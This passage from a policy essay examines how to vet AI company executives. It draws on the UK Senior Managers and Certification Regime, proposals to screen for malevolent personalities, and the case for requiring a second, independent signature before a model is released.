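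These questions still burden immigrants more, since someone who grew up in Shanghai will have more contacts there than someone from Ohio. The company can limit the unfairness by distinguishing ordinary family ties from hidden payments or lies about a relationship. It could also require a second person to approve any copying of weights by an employee whose relatives are vulnerable to threats. This protects the employee too, because a foreign service gains less by threatening someone who can't act alone.

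## Proposals to vet the executives of AI companies

The schemes for vetting staff mostly protect model weights, so they could miss a chief executive who never touches the weights but misleads the board. A closer precedent is the fit-and-proper test that several countries use in banking, in which a regulator checks that a person is honest and competent enough to run a firm. AI companies don't seem to face an equivalent test, but there are several proposals for keeping dangerous people out of their top jobs.

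### Fit-and-proper tests in UK banking

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers escaped blame "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave.

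The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how a bank gets approval to appoint a chief executive or board chair. The bank first has to satisfy itself that the candidate is fit and proper. It must collect references about the candidate's conduct from all relevant employers of the past six years. It then applies to the regulators, whose staff study the file and sometimes interview the candidate.

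An approved manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business it covers. The bank reassesses its senior managers and other important risk-takers every year. If something goes badly wrong, the regulators know who was responsible for that area and can investigate that person. Separate pay rules let the bank withhold or reclaim bonuses.

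Compulsory references would be valuable in AI, where a former employer can refuse to comment, but they wouldn't always be frank. In interviews for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024), some senior people in the financial industry, especially the lawyers, worried that former employees might sue over a bad reference, which leads firms to write vague ones. In the PRA's survey, 85% of firms said the references they received were always or mostly good enough, though a firm that receives a bland reference can't tell what the writer left out.

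Six years would also be too short for many founders. A founder who has run the same AI company for that long has no other recent employer, and people who work for him would write the company's reference.

### Refusals and withdrawals

Figures from the Bank of England (2021) and the FCA (2021) show that the regulators almost never refuse anyone:

| Regulator | Applications | Withdrawn | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
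| PRA, March 2016 to March 2021 | 6,323 | just over 470 | 0 |
| FCA, 2016 to 2020 | 16,577 | 1,101 | 3 |

In 2024/25, the FCA approved 92% of applications for senior manager posts, according to *Theme 1*, a page of its performance data. Across all types of application, most of those that failed were withdrawn.

Withdrawals are hard to interpret. Hickman (2023) suggests in *Reforming Bank Culture* that the regime may screen out far more people than are refused, because any doubt about a candidate may lead to an early withdrawal. But candidates also withdraw because they accept another job or the bank changes its plans. The regulators turned away between almost none and about 7% of candidates, depending on how many withdrawals were really refusals.

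Firms and candidates have good reason to avoid a formal decision. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) notes that even approving someone with conditions requires formal notices, which carry a stigma, so regulators seldom do it. A quiet withdrawal spares an honest candidate with a weak application that stigma, but it may leave the next employer unaware that a regulator had doubts.

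The checks are fairly light. In 2020, the FCA received 7,067 applications and completed 132 interviews. An AI regulator with a few dozen executives to assess could interview all of them and read far more about each one.

### Whether the regime reduces misconduct

In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms subject to the regime reported that it had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA advises caution because firms were answering their own regulator. It also cites a separate survey of bank employees, in which the share who agreed that senior leaders take responsibility rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The rise is mildly encouraging, but without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how much of it was due to the regime.

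Australia has a similar regime. Using a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations there, Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023, *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*) found that executives felt more accountable and managed risk more diligently. But this is evidence about how executives describe their work, and one who conceals something might describe it the same way.

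Official counts of misconduct are also hard to interpret. UK firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, who held roughly 7,850 posts. That is about one report a year for every 2,200 posts. The low rate could mean that senior managers rarely broke the rules, or that firms were not disciplining or reporting those who did.

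Prosecutors and regulators can't deter many people if they rarely act. By early 2021 the FCA had opened 46 investigations into senior managers and closed 15 without action. Hickman could find only one successful case under the regime by January 2023. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, was fined a fraction of a year's pay for trying to identify a whistleblower. The law firm HSF Kramer obtained figures showing that the FCA opened 12 cases against senior managers in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in the first ten months of 2024.

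Hickman accepts that a lack of cases could also mean that the regime prevents misconduct. Some of the people she and Brener later interviewed saw more conscientious decisions under it and better records of who had decided what. Others described managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risk to protect themselves. Some of that caution would be welcome in an AI company, because a manager who fears personal blame has a reason to record that a safeguard failed. But the same fear could lead another manager to avoid being told about the failure.

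The yearly check has the least support of any part of the regime. Banks told the government that it meant thousands of assessments and that the certificate had become a formality. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*, an academic analysis, had already warned against mistaking compliance with the regime for a sound culture. In April 2026 the government announced that it would remove yearly certification from the law and let firms make some senior appointments by notifying the regulators instead of asking permission. These changes need new legislation. Meanwhile, the FCA (2026) has simplified some of its own rules as part of a plan to halve the burden on firms.

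The government intends to keep personal accountability and prior approval for some posts, so the reforms don't show that vetting executives is pointless. But they suggest that an AI regime should avoid yearly forms in which a company certifies its own leaders.

### Measures of malevolence that nobody can fake

Bank regulators look mostly at competence and past conduct. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, want to measure personality. They worry about people with very high levels of narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy or sadism. Dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have had these traits, and people who have them often have a strong desire for power. One such person might use advanced AI to take permanent control of the world.

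Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to long-term risks is fairly weak. Historians may also notice cruelty and vanity more readily in leaders who did terrible things. But if malevolence makes atrocities somewhat more likely, even without being their main cause, keeping malevolent people away from the most powerful technology would still be very valuable.

The most dangerous people, in this account, are hard to find because they have enough self-control to stay out of prison and away from psychiatrists, and enough charm to seem selfless. They can easily lie in an interview or on a questionnaire, so Althaus and Baumann call for "manipulation-proof" measures. They consider ratings by former associates, but a manipulator may have fooled or bribed the raters. They also consider performance tests that hide their purpose, but these seem to have low validity. They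 have more hope for brain scans that could detect, for example, pleasure at the sight of someone in pain.

A trusted public test for malevolence could let everyone know that everyone else had seen the same result. Many people privately suspected that Hitler and Stalin were malevolent, but anyone who said so risked reprisals, and others could dismiss the accusation as slander. Colleagues who doubted Bankman-Fried might have got further with that kind of evidence.

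No physiological test for psychopathy is ready to be used to vet executives, and there are reasons to doubt that one is close. Researchers have found differences in brain activity, pupil size and startle reactions between people with high and low levels of psychopathic traits, but many of the differences are small. Much of the research also used prisoners, who tend to have less self-control than people with psychopathic traits who avoid getting caught. A test developed from prisoners' brain scans could easily miss a psychopathic executive with good self-control.

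Measures that are hard to fake also tend to be noisier than questionnaires, so supporters hope to combine several. Five such tests, each with a validity of .15 and with unrelated errors, would have a combined validity of about .32. That is similar to the validity of an ordinary integrity test, but coaching wouldn't help much. The combination would still miss most offenders when offenders are rare.

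Even a perfect test for sadism might miss the executives who matter most here. A chief executive who hides a failed safety test because they fear a more reckless competitor may still be horrified by pictures of suffering, and so pass the sadism test.

A different approach is to test conduct secretly, as some police forces do by giving officers staged opportunities to misbehave. An AI company's board could arrange for the chief executive to receive a worrying test result and see whether he reports it. This would measure almost exactly the behaviour that concerns the board. It would also require engineers to deceive their boss, and a chief executive who found out would be on his guard from then on.

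### Excluding "dark personalities"

Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD, applies a similar idea to AI companies in *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (IMD, 2023), written just after OpenAI had dismissed and reinstated Altman. He argues that narcissism and a taste for risk can help an ordinary technology firm by attracting investors, and that the worst outcome is usually bankruptcy. But he says AI may resemble a weapon of mass destruction, and the military assesses the people who control such weapons.

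The comparison has a weakness that Watkins doesn't discuss, which is that nobody has shown how much harm the military programmes prevent.

Watkins offers an illustrative questionnaire of 40 statements, such as "I am a risk-taker" and "I seldom think about the effects of my actions on others". He says trained psychologists would carry out a real assessment, but he thinks the first three sections, on impulsiveness, mistrust and lack of empathy, would be enough to exclude people with dark personalities. However, they would exclude only those who answered honestly, because any ambitious executive could see which answers to give.

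Other statements might count against good candidates. "I worry a lot about making mistakes" is a sign of anxiety, but many people would want an AI company's head of safety to agree with it. Questions about low mood and hearing voices could also make the questionnaire a medical examination under American employment law. Watkins doubted Altman's fitness partly because of a reported remark about keeping guns, gold and gas masks for a catastrophe. Stockpiling supplies is not evidence of dishonesty, and a serious assessment would have to avoid this kind of diagnosis from a distance.

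### Willingness to give up power

Another argument is that assessors should pay less attention to what leaders value and more to how they act when safety would mean giving up power. Leaders' ultimate goals matter most if their company defeats every competitor and they can do as they like. Until then, they will repeatedly face choices in which they could gain an advantage by cutting a test short or keeping regulators out, and two leaders with the same admirable goals may choose very differently.

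Many safety measures require little sacrifice from a company, and some, such as publishing safety research, may even help it recruit. An assessor would learn more from decisions that required a larger sacrifice, such as delaying a release while a competitor went ahead, supporting a law that would bind the company, or giving outsiders a veto they could actually use. Such decisions are harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire, because the leader has to give something up to make them.

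This approach looks better than personality testing because it relies on conduct similar to the conduct that matters. But choices that involve sacrifice still need interpretation. A leader who refuses to slow down may sincerely believe that staying ahead lets the company make AI safer. A patient manipulator might give up a little power now to gain trust and much more power later. And a formal veto may have little effect, as OpenAI's directors found when they fired Sam Altman and couldn't keep him out.

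People who readily give up power are less likely to be running AI companies, because at some point they may have stepped aside for someone else. An assessor may therefore find that none of the leaders has ever made a large sacrifice. As with broken promises, no one seems to have tested whether a leader's record of such sacrifices predicts later misconduct.

### Who could assess a founder

The board is the obvious body to assess executives, but some founders have enough votes to replace the directors. Bangor University's *Stricter oversight needed as financial misconduct drives risk-taking in banking* (2025) describes research on US banks, where larger and more independent boards often weakened the link between misconduct and risky lending. Even a robust board might struggle to do this if the chief executive had extensive power.

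Bank regulators avoid this problem because banks need their permission to fill certain posts, no matter who controls the votes. Giving a regulator the same power over AI companies would require a law. Without one, large investors or customers could insist on an assessment before signing a contract, while the founder still needs them.

The assessor should not depend on the executive. A psychologist or law firm that hopes for more work from the company has a reason to be lenient, and the company may publish only a favourable summary. An outside body could choose the assessor, charge the company a fixed fee and send the full report to directors whom the executive can't dismiss. Ratings by colleagues would need similar protection.

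A government assessor would be independent of the company but still subject to political pressure. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could falsely label their opponents psychopaths. A president who wanted to misuse a company's AI could have the company's leader declared unfit and wait for a more compliant successor. The UK regime offers some protection, because people can challenge a formal decision before a tribunal. That protection would work better for allegations about conduct than for a diagnosis, because an executive accused of lying to a regulator can dispute the documents but would find it very hard to disprove a claim of narcissism.

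The contents of a test would also leak, because so few people run frontier AI companies that the first to take it could soon describe it to the others. The results might leak too, and a psychological profile of a chief executive would be useful to competitors and foreign intelligence services. Advance knowledge of the method is less of a problem for a review of past conduct, because an executive who has already lied in board papers isn't helped by knowing that an assessor will compare them with engineers' emails.

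Vetting is hardest when an executive already has the job, because removing someone takes stronger evidence than rejecting a candidate. A company could still decide in advance which events will trigger a review, such as a wave of resignations or a sworn accusation of dishonesty. Large advances in the company's own models should probably be on the list. A chief executive whose systems have just become able to automate AI research has gained a great deal of power without a promotion, and experiments give some reason to expect people to behave worse when their power grows.

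If outside auditors had access to both the test results the engineers saw and those the board saw, they could catch a dishonest executive by comparing the two. They would not need to judge whether anyone is fit for the job.

### Limits on what one person can decide

A company can also make its executives' character matter less by ensuring that no one can do serious harm alone. Althaus and Baumann themselves suspect that checks and balances are among the best defences against malevolent leaders, and that political thinkers discovered most of them long ago.

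Suppose one chief executive in ten would hide a failed safety test in order to release a model. The company could vet its chief executive with the screen from the earlier calculations, which lowers a 10% risk to 8% among those who pass. Or it could require a second person who sees the same results to approve the release. Suppose this person would join the deception one time in ten, but half the time if picked by a dishonest chief executive.

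| Who must approve the release | Chance that the failure stays hidden |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | 10% |
| Chief executive, screened | 8% |
| Chief executive and someone he picked | 5% |
| Chief executive and someone chosen independently | 1% |
| The same two people, both screened | 0.6% |

Requiring a second signature helps far more than screening, provided the chief executive doesn't choose the second signer. It is also fair, because the rule applies to honest and dishonest leaders alike, and it works on founders who would never agree to a test. The 1% estimate is optimistic, however, because two people at the same company may both own its shares and fear the same competitor, so their failures are unlikely to be independent.

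Shared decisions can be slow, which could be dangerous in an emergency. A company could therefore require two people to approve releasing a model or switching off a safeguard, but let one person stop a release or shut a system down. It could apply the same rule to access to its strongest internal models and have an outsider review how the chief executive uses them.

The larger risk, which led to the UK's bank regime, is that if five people approve a decision, each can later say that he relied on the others. The PRA says collective and individual responsibility can reinforce each other. In an AI company, the board might have to approve a release while one named executive signs a statement that the directors have received every relevant test result.

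Vetting and limits on power support each other. The second signatory and the directors also have to be chosen, and their records and independence deserve as much attention as the chief executive's. The signed statements would in turn give future assessors better evidence than a personality score. If an executive signs a statement that the board has seen everything, and an auditor then finds a result the board never saw, the assessor can investigate a specific, dated claim by a named person.
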